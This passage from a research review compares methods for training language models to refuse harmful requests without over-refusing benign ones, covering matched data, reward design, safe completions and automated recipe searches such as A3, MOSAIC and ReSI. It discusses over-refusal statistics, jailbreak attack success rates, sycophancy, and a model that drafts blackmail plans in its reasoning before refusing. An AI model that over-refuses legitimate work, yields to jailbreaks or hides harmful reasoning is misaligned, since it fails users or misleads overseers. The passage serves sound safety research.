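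Researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving them legally. They then trained a version of Llama-3-8B with most of its original safety training removed. The model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests before training and all of them after training on harmful requests alone.

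When Xue and colleagues added benign examples and gave them 80% of the weight, the model still refused 71% of the cleaned-up requests. It refused only 45% of looser paraphrases that dropped many of the original details. The model was more likely to refuse benign requests that were closer to the harmful training data.

This also suggests why adding general benign data doesn't help much. If "create a video" appears only in requests that the model learns to refuse, the phrase predicts refusal about as well as "fake testimonial" does. One example of a helpful answer to a request to create a video weakens that link at least a little, while a thousand examples about baking bread don't change it.

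Correct labels may not be enough either. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied training data that includes benign look-alikes with helpful answers. The parameter updates from harmful requests mostly point in similar directions, so they add up, while updates from the look-alikes are more scattered. The harmful updates are also more similar to the update that would teach the model to refuse a look-alike than to the one that teaches it to answer. The look-alikes therefore only weakly counteract the strong combined effect of the harmful requests, which moves the model towards refusal.

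Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, identifies the few directions that dominate the training updates from harmful prompts and removes those directions from the updates for benign look-alikes, leaving the harmful-prompt updates unchanged. It also trains the model to keep its internal representations of the two groups apart. Chen and colleagues report relative gains over the next-best method of up to 14.03% in reducing over-refusal and up to 1.20% in safety. Gains on both measures would suggest that the model better distinguishes harmful prompts from benign ones, but these figures are best cases and may not come from the same model.

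Studies disagree about how well models already separate harmful requests from harmless look-alikes. Chen and colleagues plotted the internal representations of Llama-2-7B-Chat and found the two groups visibly separate in a middle layer, with more overlap in later layers. Lu and colleagues found that classifiers using internal features made too many mistakes to be reliable. A two-dimensional plot is weaker evidence than a classifier's accuracy, so it would be unwise to assume that a model already distinguishes the two groups reliably and only needs training to respond to them differently.

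### Benign examples that match the harmful ones

Xue and colleagues turned their cleaned-up requests into training data. Each one, together with the harmful request it came from, is essentially a contrast pair. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, using the same harmful data in both cases:

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Ordinary chat refused | Maths problems refused | OR-Bench hard subset refused | Harmful requests not refused |
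|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| With general benign data | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| With matched benign data | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The model trained with general benign data refused almost every grade-school maths problem, which is surprising because its training included thousands of helpful answers. Lu and colleagues also combined refusals with Alpaca data, but their Llama-3-8B refused only 41% of their OR-Bench prompts, compared with 99.9% for Xue and colleagues' model. Something else in Xue and colleagues' training setup probably contributed, so the gap between the last two rows may overstate the advantage of matched data.

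Matched data improved discrimination much more on hard benign prompts than on ordinary chat. With ordinary chat as the benign set, d is about 2.0 for the model trained on general data and 2.2 for the model trained on matched data, so the second model is mostly just less strict. With the hard subset, d is about −0.8 for general data and 1.2 for matched data. The first value is negative because the model trained on general data refused the hard benign prompts slightly more often than the harmful ones.

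The benign data has to be closely matched. When Xue and colleagues built it from the looser paraphrases, refusals of ordinary chat rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while the share of harmful requests not refused fell from 8% to about 4%. The model became stricter but somewhat worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones. Their claim that matched data brings refusals below the original model's level didn't hold on any test set in their supervised fine-tuning experiments, and it held on only one of the five benign sets with each of two other training methods.

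**Contrastive refinement.** Lu and colleagues use look-alikes differently. Before any safety training, they add a stage that changes how the model represents the two kinds of request:

1. They take 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from another dataset.
2. They train the model so that prompts of the same kind have similar representations in a middle layer and prompts of different kinds have dissimilar ones. Pairs that the model finds hard to separate count for more.
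3. They keep the later layers fixed during this stage, so that the change has to happen in the earlier ones.
4. They then run the ordinary safety training, with 1,000 refusals and 20,000 general instructions.

If the first stage works, K between harmful prompts and look-alikes falls, and the refusals in the last step spread less. When Lu and colleagues measured K again afterwards, it had fallen substantially.

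They also tried the simpler option of adding the XSTest prompts to the ordinary training data. XSTest is no longer a fair test for models trained on it, so the over-refusal rates here come from OR-Bench:

| Model and recipe | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Estimated d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals only | 28% | 28% | 1.2 |
| with XSTest prompts added | 31% | 23% | 1.2 |
| with contrastive refinement | 17% | 19% | 1.8 |
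| Qwen2.5-7B, refusals only | 66% | 5% | 1.2 |
| with XSTest prompts added | 47% | 5% | 1.7 |
| with contrastive refinement | 29% | 6% | 2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusals only | 41% | 7% | 1.7 |
| with XSTest prompts added | 41% | 9% | 1.6 |
| with contrastive refinement | 15% | 9% | 2.4 |

Contrastive refinement provides some of the clearest evidence that a training method can improve discrimination. It raised d by 0.6 to 0.9 in all three models, while adding the same prompts to the training data helped only one. Contrastive refinement lowered both rates only in the smallest model. In the other two, harmful compliance rose by one or two points while over-refusal fell by 26 points or more. A developer who wanted both rates to fall could probably make those two models slightly stricter and keep most of the drop in over-refusal.

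The method can make a model's answers worse. When a judge model compared the refined versions of the two larger models with versions trained only on refusals, it preferred the refined versions' answers about 46% of the time. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a set of science questions (OpenBookQA) fell from 45% to 39%. Removing a refusal direction from the activations, as in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, gave almost the same harmful-compliance and over-refusal rates on Qwen2.5-7B, but the judge preferred those answers only 36% of the time. Two methods with nearly the same rates can therefore produce assistants of quite different quality.

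### How much of each kind of example

Li and colleagues wanted a small dataset with both kinds of example. To choose the harmful examples, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret, such as one for biological weapons. They picked requests that together activated as many safety-related features as possible relative to their length.

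For the benign half, one language model rewrote harmless prompts to sound more dangerous until a safety filter flagged them. A second model checked that the prompts were still harmless, and a third wrote answers that help with the harmless part and decline or redirect anything risky. A human expert checked 200 of these prompts and judged 91% to be harmless but likely to provoke a refusal.

To choose the proportions, Li and colleagues trained the same Llama-3.1-8B model on a grid of mixtures. Each cell gives the rate of unsafe responses followed by the over-refusal rate:

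| Safety examples | No over-refusal examples | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 / 13.0 | 1.90 / 3.2 | 1.95 / 2.0 | 1.55 / 2.2 | 1.60 / 1.2 | 1.50 / 1.0 |
| 1,200 | 0.85 / 12.0 | 1.45 / 4.0 | 1.45 / 2.8 | 1.10 / 2.8 | 1.10 / 1.4 | 1.20 / 1.8 |
| 1,400 | 0.80 / 12.2 | 1.15 / 5.0 | 1.10 / 2.4 | 1.10 / 4.2 | 1.10 / 2.0 | 1.05 / 1.6 |

The chosen mixture has 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 over-refusal examples, and it gave 1.10% unsafe responses and 1.4% over-refusal. It is one of three mixtures, out of 15, for which no other mixture lowers one rate without raising the other. The other two are 1,000 safety examples with 1,400 over-refusal examples (1.50% unsafe responses and 1.0% over-refusal) and 1,400 of each (1.05% and 1.6%). With equal weights on the two rates, the chosen mixture ties with the first of these, since both have rates that add up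 to 2.50 percentage points.

The chosen mixture, with 1,200 examples of each type, and the one with 1,400 of each also differ by only one unsafe response on 2,000 harmful validation prompts and one refusal on 500 benign ones, so the grid can't show that the chosen mixture is best. The first 600 over-refusal examples had a much larger effect than the next 800. Added to 1,200 safety examples, the first 600 cut over-refusal from 12% to 4% but raised unsafe responses from 0.85% to 1.45%.

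Without over-refusal examples, increasing the safety data from 600 to 1,800 examples raised over-refusal only from 11.4% to 12.2%. Both amounts are below the 2,000 examples at which Bianchi and colleagues say over-refusal gets worse, so this result does not contradict theirs.

Li and colleagues took the validation prompts from the same sources as the training data and put the benign ones through the same rewriting process. On other benchmarks, the rates were much higher. The comparison below averages six harmful sets and five benign ones, and every version used 2,400 examples:

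| Training data | Over-refusal | Unsafe responses | Estimated d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | 56.5% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
| Over-refusal examples only | 18.1% | 27.4% | 1.5 |
| Half of each | 27.7% | 4.4% | 2.3 |

All three points are on the frontier, so the rates alone don't show that the mixture is better, but the estimates of d suggest that it is. If the balanced model were merely halfway between the other two in strictness, its d would be between 1.5 and 1.9. An over-refusal rate of 27.7% is still about 20 times the 1.4% from the validation set, which is a good reason not to judge a recipe on prompts that resemble its training data.

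**Starting from a model that is already safe.** Adding benign look-alikes doesn't always make a model better at telling harmful requests from benign ones than it was before. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) worked with two Llama models that Meta had already trained for safety. They gave each model 5,000 disguised harmful requests and sampled 64 responses to each request. They kept the requests that got both harmful and safe responses, and trained the model on its own safe responses to them.

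One group of models trained only on these harmful requests. Another also trained on an equal number of benign requests that look like attacks, with long role-play setups but harmless aims. The table shows results for the 8B model on held-out prompts from WildJailbreak:

| Training data | Over-refusal on attack-like benign prompts | Attack success | Estimated d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.4% | 11.5% | 2.0 |
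| Hardest harmful requests | 83.8% | 2.1% | 1.0 |
| Hardest, mixed with benign | 49.0% | 5.1% | 1.7 |
| Random harmful requests, mixed with benign | 30.0% | 7.9% | 1.9 |

Training on harmful requests alone made the model much stricter but worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones, as measured by d. Mixing in benign requests reversed most of the drop in d but didn't raise it above the original model's. On these prompts, a system prompt that made the original model stricter might have done about as well as the random mixture. The 3B model shows the same pattern, with a d of 1.9 before training and about 1.4 after either kind of mixed training.

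Gupta and colleagues prefer training on the hardest requests because fewer attacks then succeed. In these figures, it also leads to many more refusals than training on a random selection, which has the higher d on the 8B model. Hard examples seem to reduce successful attacks mostly by making the model stricter overall.

Meta's results probably differ from those of Li and colleagues because the models started with different amounts of safety training. Li and colleagues' model had none, so it had a lot to learn about where harmful requests begin. Meta's models had presumably learned the easier distinctions already, and a few thousand more examples mainly made them more cautious about anything that looks like an attack.

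### Rewards that cover both errors

In reinforcement learning, a reward for safety alone would teach the model to refuse everything.

*AlphaAlign* (2025) scores responses to harmful and benign requests differently. The model earns credit for refusing a harmful request. On a benign request, it earns credit only if its answer is both safe and compliant, so a refusal earns nothing.

It is possible to work out how strict such a reward should make a model. Suppose the model can't be sure about a request, and a share q of training requests that look like it are harmful. A refusal earns a if the request is harmful, and a compliant answer earns b if it is benign. On average, refusing earns q × a and answering earns (1 − q) × b. Refusing is therefore the better choice when:

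q > b ÷ (a + b)

If training rewards correct refusals and correct answers equally, the model should refuse when q, the probability that a request is harmful, is above one half. If a correct refusal earns twice the reward of a correct answer, the model should refuse when q is above one third. Changing the rewards therefore changes how strict the model is. Adding more harmful requests to the training mixture also makes it stricter, because this raises q for every ambiguous request.

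Neither change by itself helps the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. To do that, the model has to extract more information from each request, so that q moves closer to 0 or 1. Reinforcement learning can encourage this, because a model that reasons before answering gets more reward if its reasoning is informative. *AlphaAlign* reports stronger refusal of harmful requests and less over-refusal, which would mean that the model discriminates better and has not just become more or less strict.

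**Constrained training.** An earlier approach was to write a limit into the training itself. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They then maximised helpfulness while keeping average harm below a fixed level. In practice, such training maximises

helpfulness − λ × harm

and adjusts λ as it goes. While the model's average harm is above the limit, λ rises, and when harm is below the limit, λ falls. The developer chooses the limit and the algorithm finds the weight. This is convenient, but λ mainly determines how cautious the model should be. It doesn't give the model any new information about which requests are harmful.

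Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, tried to get the benefit of two rewards without reinforcement learning. They train on pairs of answers to the same request and set a target for how strongly the model should prefer the more helpful one. In the basic version, the target is:

- 1.5 if only the more helpful answer is safe
- 1 if both answers are safe
- 0 if neither is safe
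- −0.5 if only the less helpful answer is safe

A negative target means the model should prefer the less helpful answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward that multiplies a safety term by a helpfulness term.

On the Mistral model, the new method scored 95.24 for harmlessness and 13.33 for helpfulness, close to the best on both. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains the model to prefer the better answer in each pair, scored 96.91 for harmlessness but only 4.34 for helpfulness when trained on safety data alone. When DPO was trained on safety and helpfulness data mixed without distinguishing the two aims, it scored 39.71 and 14.71.

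That improvement is too large to come from a change in strictness. But the helpfulness score comes from general instructions, few of which sound dangerous. Meta found with Llama 2 that a model can do well on such prompts and still refuse many borderline ones.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that models often decide whether to refuse before reasoning through the request. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models and scored both the reasoning and the final answers for harmfulness. Most of the reasoning stayed safe throughout, but when it became harmful, the answer usually did too.

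Reasoning helps in mathematics partly because a model can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and recover. Kim and Kumar wanted something similar for safety, with a model that works through the harmful interpretation of a request and then still gives a safe answer. On harmful requests, they therefore used two rewards that pull in opposite directions:

- Reasoning reward = harmfulness of the reasoning, up to a maximum of 0.3
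- Answer reward = 1 − harmfulness of the answer

On harmless requests, the reward is a score for helpfulness.

Kim and Kumar needed three attempts to make the method work. In the first, they added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole response. The answers quickly became safe, after which the model could increase its reward only by making its reasoning more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless requests and made the answers to them less helpful.

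The second attempt skipped responses whose answers were already as safe as possible. The goal was to make the reasoning more harmful, but it became less harmful because the easiest way to write a safe answer is to reason safely. The third attempt applied the reasoning reward only to the reasoning and the answer reward only to the answer. The reasoning became moderately more harmful, and the answers stayed safe.

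They measured how often the final model, SEAR-1.5B, resisted two automated attacks and how often it answered benign prompts from XSTest, FORTRESS and a third set. They then combined the two success rates:

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR-1.5B (separate rewards for reasoning and answer) | 0.930 |
| Same training, sum of both rewards applied to the whole response | 0.910 |
| Same training, answer reward only | 0.892 |
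| TARS 7B, a larger model from earlier work | 0.909 |

The combined score is the quadratic mean of the two success rates, which is the square root of the average of their squares. This is an odd choice because it favours models with unequal success rates, and a model that refuses everything would score 0.71.

Even so, the gain probably reflects an improvement in d, not just a change in strictness. If SEAR-1.5B and the model trained on answers alone had the same d, the gap between 0.930 and 0.892 would require the second model to have one error rate below about 2% and the other above 20%. The version with summed rewards shows about half of the gain, so the reward for harmful reasoning and its separate assignment seem to matter about equally.

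When an attacker wrote the beginning of each model's reasoning, SEAR-1.5B also gave slightly safer answers than the model trained on answers alone. Their average safety scores were 0.901 and 0.869, respectively, on one set of harmful prompts, and 0.815 and 0.769 on another.

As a side effect of this method, the model deliberately writes harmful text in its reasoning before giving a safe answer. In one of Kim and Kumar's examples, it starts planning how to blackmail someone before it refuses. Their safety measure covers only the answer, so it will understate how much harmful help users get if they can read the reasoning.

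### Safe completions

All of the methods so far treat refusal as the right response to a harmful request. This causes trouble when a benign user and a malicious one could ask the same question. Someone who asks how much current it takes to ignite a firework may be setting up a display or building a bomb. A model trained to either comply or refuse has to guess the user's intent, and either response will be wrong for one of these users.

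OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (August 2025) shifts safety training from judging whether the user's intent is good or bad to judging whether the model's answer is safe. The training rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within that limit. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.

The reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an unsafe answer earns little however useful it is, and a more serious violation costs more. A refusal can still earn some credit if it explains the problem and offers a safe alternative. With invented scores between 0 and 1, the firework question might look like this:

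| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact current, wiring and parts | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| General principles and safety rules, no settings | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal that suggests a licensed supplier | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Flat refusal | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The second answer is best regardless of who is asking. It gives the display technician less than they wanted but more than a refusal would, and it gives the bomb-maker little that isn't in a textbook.

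OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model that it had trained to refuse. The two models differ in many other ways, which makes the comparison hard to interpret, but OpenAI also ran controlled experiments to isolate the effect of the safety training. In both the comparison and the experiments, the model trained on safe completions was safer, especially on dual-use prompts, where the same information can serve good or bad purposes. Its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, but the results fit with the approach of Li and colleagues, who wrote answers for their benign examples that also help with the harmless part of a request and leave out the rest.

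A model can't become both safer and more helpful just by being stricter. But improving on both doesn't show better discrimination, at least not in the sense of d, because the model may be no better at recognising who is dangerous. It has a third possible response, which the signal-detection model leaves out and which works reasonably well for both dangerous and harmless users.

### The two rates when answers come in degrees

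Safe completions also make the original two rates harder to use. Suppose model A refuses 10% of benign requests and answers the rest fully, while model B never refuses but leaves out a fifth of what each user needed. B's users lose twice as much help on average, yet the over-refusal rate is 10% for A and 0% for B.

A developer can grade the answers instead:

- Help lost = the average of (1 − helpfulness) over benign requests
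- Harm given = the average severity of the responses to harmful requests

If every refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and every other answer scores 1, help lost equals the over-refusal rate, which in the example is 10% for A and 20% for B. Harm given is close to the average risk score in FORTRESS and, like that score, doesn't distinguish rare complete failures from frequent small ones. For the most serious harms, a developer should therefore also count how often the severity exceeds a fixed level.

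Both graded measures still run from better to worse, so dominance, the frontier and the selection rules work as before. However, the measurements are harder. Al Hasan and Biswas found that judge models agree well on whether a response is a refusal, but the rates at which they label responses harmful can differ by a factor of ten. Grading how harmful a response is and how much help is missing leaves more room for disagreement.

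The graded measures also score each answer separately. An attacker could ask ten dual-use questions, get a safe partial answer to each and put the pieces together. A flat refusal gives that attacker nothing to combine, so it may still be the better response for a small number of very dangerous topics, even if some benign users don't get the help they need.

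## Automated searches that have used both rates

In 2026, several teams let a program choose the training recipe. Each program repeatedly proposes a recipe, trains a model, measures the result and decides what to keep. The programs differ most in how they use the harmful-compliance and over-refusal rates together to make that decision.

### A3: a limit on failures, then the fewest false positives

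*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that repairs one kind of safety failure at a time. It starts from a single example and first works out how far the problem extends. A language model describes why the example made the target model misbehave, and this description becomes the first hypothesis about which category of requests should cause the same failure. Each later hypothesis changes at most two things about an earlier one, such as the topic or structure of the request.

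For every hypothesis, the agent writes 20 harmful requests and 20 benign ones that keep the pattern but replace the harmful part. Before proposing more hypotheses, it gets both error rates for all earlier ones. Ten rounds with five or six hypotheses each produce roughly 1,000 to 1,200 requests of each kind.

Another agent then tunes the training for 30 iterations. Each time, it sets the weight of each hypothesis, the share of ordinary post-training data, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the size of the LoRA adapter (a small set of added parameters that training changes while the original ones stay fixed). It trains the target model, measures it and adds the result to a log, which it reads before the next iteration. The goal is a limit rule:

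minimise the false-positive rate, subject to a safety failure rate below 5% and a capability loss of at most 1%

The false-positive rate measures over-refusal in only one of the three experiments, the one that trained Qwen-2.5-7B to resist jailbreaks that combine several simple tricks. In the sycophancy experiment, a false positive means not accepting a user's valid correction, and in the political neutrality experiment, it means hedging on a plain factual question.

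Zhang and colleagues plotted both rates for the 30 iterations, marked the frontier on the validation data, and retested the frontier recipes on hypotheses left out of training. In this retest, the model tuned against sycophancy failed on 5.3% of the harmful requests and 1.1% of the benign ones. The retest set has only about 100 requests of each kind, so 5.3% is within one request of the 5% limit.

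The improvement also carried over to an outside sycophancy test, where the failure rate fell from 68% to 42%, while accuracy on MMLU-Pro barely changed (52.9% to 52.4%). Zhang and colleagues did not use an outside test for false positives. Zheng and colleagues later ran A3 as a baseline for ReSI and found that A3 raised over-refusal on XSTest by 3.6 to 5.6 points in all four of their models. A model can therefore learn to answer the benign requests written by A3's agent and still refuse more benign requests from other sources.

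Zhang and colleagues mainly compared A3 with random mixtures of 15% ordinary post-training data and 85% generated requests, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. They set the hyperparameters by hand and report that A3 did better. But A3 had 30 attempts and the random baseline had five, so A3's advantage may come from the extra attempts rather than better choices.

In another baseline, they wrote ten times as many jailbreak requests as they needed, kept the 10% that drew the worst answers, and trained on safe rewrites of those answers. The resulting model failed on 19% of harmful validation requests and 8.3% of benign ones. On the new hypotheses, it failed on 12.7% of harmful requests and 0.9% of benign ones. A3's rule would reject the model in both cases for exceeding the 5% limit, despite its very low false-positive rate on the new hypotheses.

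A3 worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B, which easily lost other abilities during training. Training on a random mixture with the hyperparameters that suited Qwen cut Llama's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this by making 85% of the mixture ordinary post-training data, leaving 15% for the safety problem. Sycophancy fell by only a little over two points and false positives by a little over six.

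The capability limit therefore determined most of the recipe. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing safety data into general post-training from the start instead of retraining a finished assistant. This seems sensible, but repeating that experiment 30 times would take much more compute.

### MOSAIC: dividing a fixed amount of data

Dou and Yang (2026), in *MOSAIC*, fixed the amount of training data at one million tokens (word fragments) and searched for the best way to divide it. Every round has the same steps:

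1. A language model reads the earlier results and sets the shares of three datasets: attacks spread over several turns, borderline benign requests, and instructions with constraints that a program can check.
2. It also sets weights for smaller groups within each dataset and picks particular kinds of failure to focus on.
3. The program draws examples until it reaches a million tokens and trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. It always starts from the original model, so a round inherits information from earlier rounds but no training.
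4. It scores the new model from 1 to 5 on resisting attacks, helping with benign requests and following instructions.
5. It sorts the failures into a profile for the next round.

The failure profile gives the average score, the failure rate and the common types of failure for each group of prompts. It groups attacks by how hard the attacker pushes and how well they hide their aim. For benign requests, it distinguishes outright refusals, evasive answers, and helpful answers with needless friction. The profile also suggests which data to add, whereas an over-refusal rate would show only that something went wrong.

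| Round | Resisting attacks | Helping with benign requests | Following instructions | Data shares (attacks / benign / instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.76 | 4.67 | 3.43 | – |
| 1 | 3.23 | 3.64 | 3.53 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| 2 | 3.39 | 3.80 | 3.57 | 40 / 40 / 20 |
| 3 | 4.46 | 4.33 | 3.70 | 35 / 45 / 20 |
| 4 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 3.58 | 35 / 45 / 20 |
| 5 | 4.67 | 4.41 | 3.65 | 35 / 45 / 20 |

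In the first round, the model became better at resisting attacks but much less helpful on benign requests, which is the familiar trade-off. Over the next two rounds, its resistance kept rising even though the share of attack data fell, so the amount of attack data can't have been the main limit on resistance.

The last three rounds have the same shares but quite different scores. Dou and Yang attribute this to the choice of examples within each dataset. In round 4, the agent concentrated on the hardest benign requests, and all the scores got worse. In round 5, it restored some easier attacks and narrowed its focus, and the scores recovered. This explanation is plausible, but each round is a single training run, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is chance.

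Only the original model and the models from rounds 3 and 5 are on the frontier. The round 3 model is there only because it scores 0.05 higher on instruction following than the round 5 model, which beats it on both other measures. The frontier is used here to report the results and doesn't control the search, since the agent sees every earlier round, including the dominated ones.

**The comparison with a random mixture.** Dou and Yang tested the round 5 model on outside benchmarks, along with a model trained on a random million-token mixture:

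| Test | Original | Random mixture | MOSAIC, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: X-Teaming | 76.0% | 1.0% | 15.0% |
| Attack success: ActorAttack | 51.0% | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| Attack success: Crescendo | 91.0% | 17.0% | 63.0% |
| Over-refusal: XSTest | 7.2% | 18.0% | 5.2% |
| Over-refusal: OKTest | 4.0% | 26.7% | 5.3% |
| Over-refusal: OR-Bench | 4.7% | 17.7% | 4.3% |
| Over-refusal: PHTest | 11.0% | 36.3% | 9.3% |
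| Instructions followed (IFEval) | 74.7% | 47.3% | 78.2% |

The MOSAIC paper concludes that its model is better balanced than the random mixture, but that depends on how the two rates are weighted. The random mixture has the lower attack success rate on all three attacks, and MOSAIC has the lower over-refusal rate on all four benign sets. On average, the random mixture has 13.2% attack success and 24.7% over-refusal, compared with 34.7% and 6.0% for MOSAIC. The random mixture does better if both rates count equally. MOSAIC does better only if a point of over-refusal counts for more than about 1.15 times as much as a point of attack success.

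With these averages, the discrimination formula gives d ≈ 0.9 for the original model, 1.8 for the random mixture and 1.9 for MOSAIC. Both kinds of training made the model much better at separating attacks from benign requests, and the two trained models differ mainly in strictness. The best reason to prefer MOSAIC is in the last row of the table. The model trained on the random mixture follows fewer than half of its instructions, which makes it a poor assistant at any level of strictness.

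The baseline also had only one attempt, while MOSAIC had five. A fairer baseline would be the best of five random mixtures. Dou and Yang leave this kind of random search to future work, along with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to pick the next trial.

### ReSI: attack, train, check, repeat

ReSI, the search that produced one of the Ministral versions compared earlier, starts each round by attacking the current model. Three attack programs work through the WildJailbreak training requests, and GPT-4o scores the model's answers from 1 to 5. ReSI keeps only the attacks whose answers score 5, which means the model did everything the attacker wanted.

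Zheng and colleagues use the same cutoff for the attack success rates they report. An answer that contains explicitly prohibited content but doesn't quite do what the attacker asked scores 4 and counts as a successful defence. Their rates are therefore lower than a harmful-compliance rate that counts any harmful help.

**Pilots.** ReSI next runs short trials, pairing each attack program with each of three training methods:

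- fine-tuning the model to criticise answers and judge whether they are safe
- fine-tuning on A3-style pairs of harmful and benign requests
- reinforcement learning with the *AlphaAlign* reward, which gives no credit for refusing a benign request

Each pilot uses 512 successful attacks and a small training budget. ReSI can also repeat one pilot with up to 2,048 attacks if that pilot's gain was small and many more attacks are available. By default, the two best recipes advance.

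The ranking depends only on the safety gain, measured as the drop in attack success on 128 validation requests, so a pilot that refused everything would come first. More realistically, a recipe with excellent discrimination and a slightly smaller safety gain could miss the shortlist before ReSI uses its over-refusal rate. A single response changes the gain by 0.8 points, so second place can easily depend on chance.

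This caused no visible problem in the one search that Zheng and colleagues document in detail, for Qwen3.6-27B, where the three pilots they list all complied with more than 99% of benign prompts.

ReSI trains a model with each shortlisted recipe on all the successful attacks from that recipe's source, then applies its Pareto gate, the limit rule described earlier. A model passes if its benign compliance and instruction following each fall by no more than three percentage points, and ReSI keeps the passing model with the largest safety gain.

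The gate checks benign compliance on only 50 XSTest prompts. Each prompt is worth two percentage points, so the new model may refuse one more prompt than the initial model but not two. Fifty prompts are too few to enforce this limit. Suppose the initial model refuses 2 of the 50, and a new recipe produces a model with a true over-refusal rate of 10%. That model has a 25% chance of refusing three or fewer prompts and passing. If the search tries four such recipes and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 68%.

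For models that already resist at least 95% of the WildJailbreak attacks, ReSI measures the safety gain on 50 H-CoT requests instead and allows attack success on WildJailbreak to rise by up to two points.

**Repairs.** When a recipe falls short, GPT-4o picks a revision from a fixed list:

- If the safety gain is small, add attacks from another program.
- If the model refuses too much, write a benign counterpart for each harmful request and sample the benign ones two or three times as often.
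- If it follows instructions less well, make 15% or 20% of the training data general tasks, or halve the learning rate or the number of updates.
- After fine-tuning, continue with reinforcement learning. This is open to models that pass the gate, and also to some that narrowly fail.

Each recipe gets up to three revisions in fine-tuning and three more in reinforcement learning. These revisions are a good reason to keep the two rates separate during a search, because a separate over-refusal rate shows whether to add attacks or benign requests, which a combined score of 80 instead of 90 doesn't show.

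In the Qwen search, for example, the best pilot had 16% attack success on H-CoT. Full training with about four times as many examples raised this to 26% and cut instruction following from the initial model's 98% to 92%, so the result failed the gate. ReSI continued from the rejected model with reinforcement learning, which lowered H-CoT attack success to 4% and raised instruction following to 96%. The model then passed, with benign compliance at 98%, compared with the initial model's 100%.

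### Both rates for ReSI's four models

The table gives each rate before and after the search. The d values use XSTest and WildJailbreak and are rough, as before.

| Model | Over-refusal (XSTest) | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | H-CoT | X-Teaming | Estimated d | Accepted rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.0% → 1.2% | 11.05% → 0.45% | 3.75% → 0% | 72% → 4% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 3.0 → 4.9 | 2 |
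| Ministral-3-14B | 4.0% → 6.8% | 85.15% → 2.60% | 53.5% → 3.0% | 98% → 18% | 100% → 27.7% | 0.7 → 3.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.6% → 1.6% | 35.15% → 0.70% | 33.25% → 2.0% | 100% → 0% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 2.2 → 4.6 | 3 |
| Safin-1 | 11.6% → 14.4% | 2.10% → 0.35% | 0.25% → 0.25% | 82% → 6% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 3.2 → 3.8 | 1 |

For Qwen and DeepSeek, the new model dominates the original. Ministral and Safin-1 each lost 2.8 points of benign compliance, just inside the three-point tolerance. Losses this close to the limit are expected when the rule gives no credit for smaller ones, although two models are weak evidence for a pattern. The estimates of d rose for all four models, so ReSI did much more than make them stricter.

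The winning recipes for Qwen and Ministral used critique training followed by reinforcement learning, while those for DeepSeek and Safin-1 used only A3-style pairs. DeepSeek's mixture changed from mostly harmful examples in the first round (5,447 harmful and 1,273 benign) to mostly benign ones in the third (2,381 harmful and 4,339 benign).

The changes in over-refusal are all small: seven of the 250 safe prompts for three of the models and five for DeepSeek. Zheng and colleagues evaluated each model once and acknowledge that single runs don't establish statistical significance.

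ReSI excludes XSTest from training, but the 50 prompts its gate uses to help select a model are also among the 250 later used to measure that model's over-refusal. In the documented Qwen search, the gate used 100 benign prompts, or 40% of the test. Selecting on these prompts would tend to make the final over-refusal rate look slightly too low. Separately reporting the rate on the remaining 200 prompts, or 150 in the Qwen search, would have avoided the problem.

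H-CoT has a worse version of the same problem, because the gate for already resistant models uses 50 H-CoT requests and the final test also has only 50. ReSI never trained on H-CoT, but Safin-1's fall from 82% to 6% was measured partly on the prompts used to select the model. X-Teaming is better evidence because it was not used in training or selection.

The Qwen figures also show how noisy a small benign set can be. Benign compliance fell from 100% to 98% at the gate but rose from 96.0% to 98.8% on the full test, for what appears to be the same pair of models. Even the direction of the change depends on which prompts the developer uses, or on chance variation in the responses.

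*Safin-1.5* (2026), from the Safin Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, where ReSI was also developed, applies the ReSI loop to a model with a different internal design. The model has a learned safety memory that it can consult at any point in a conversation. Dangerous knowledge about biology and computer attacks is moved into separate parts of the network, called removable experts. ReSI trains the complete model but attacks, measures and gates the version intended for the public, which omits those experts.

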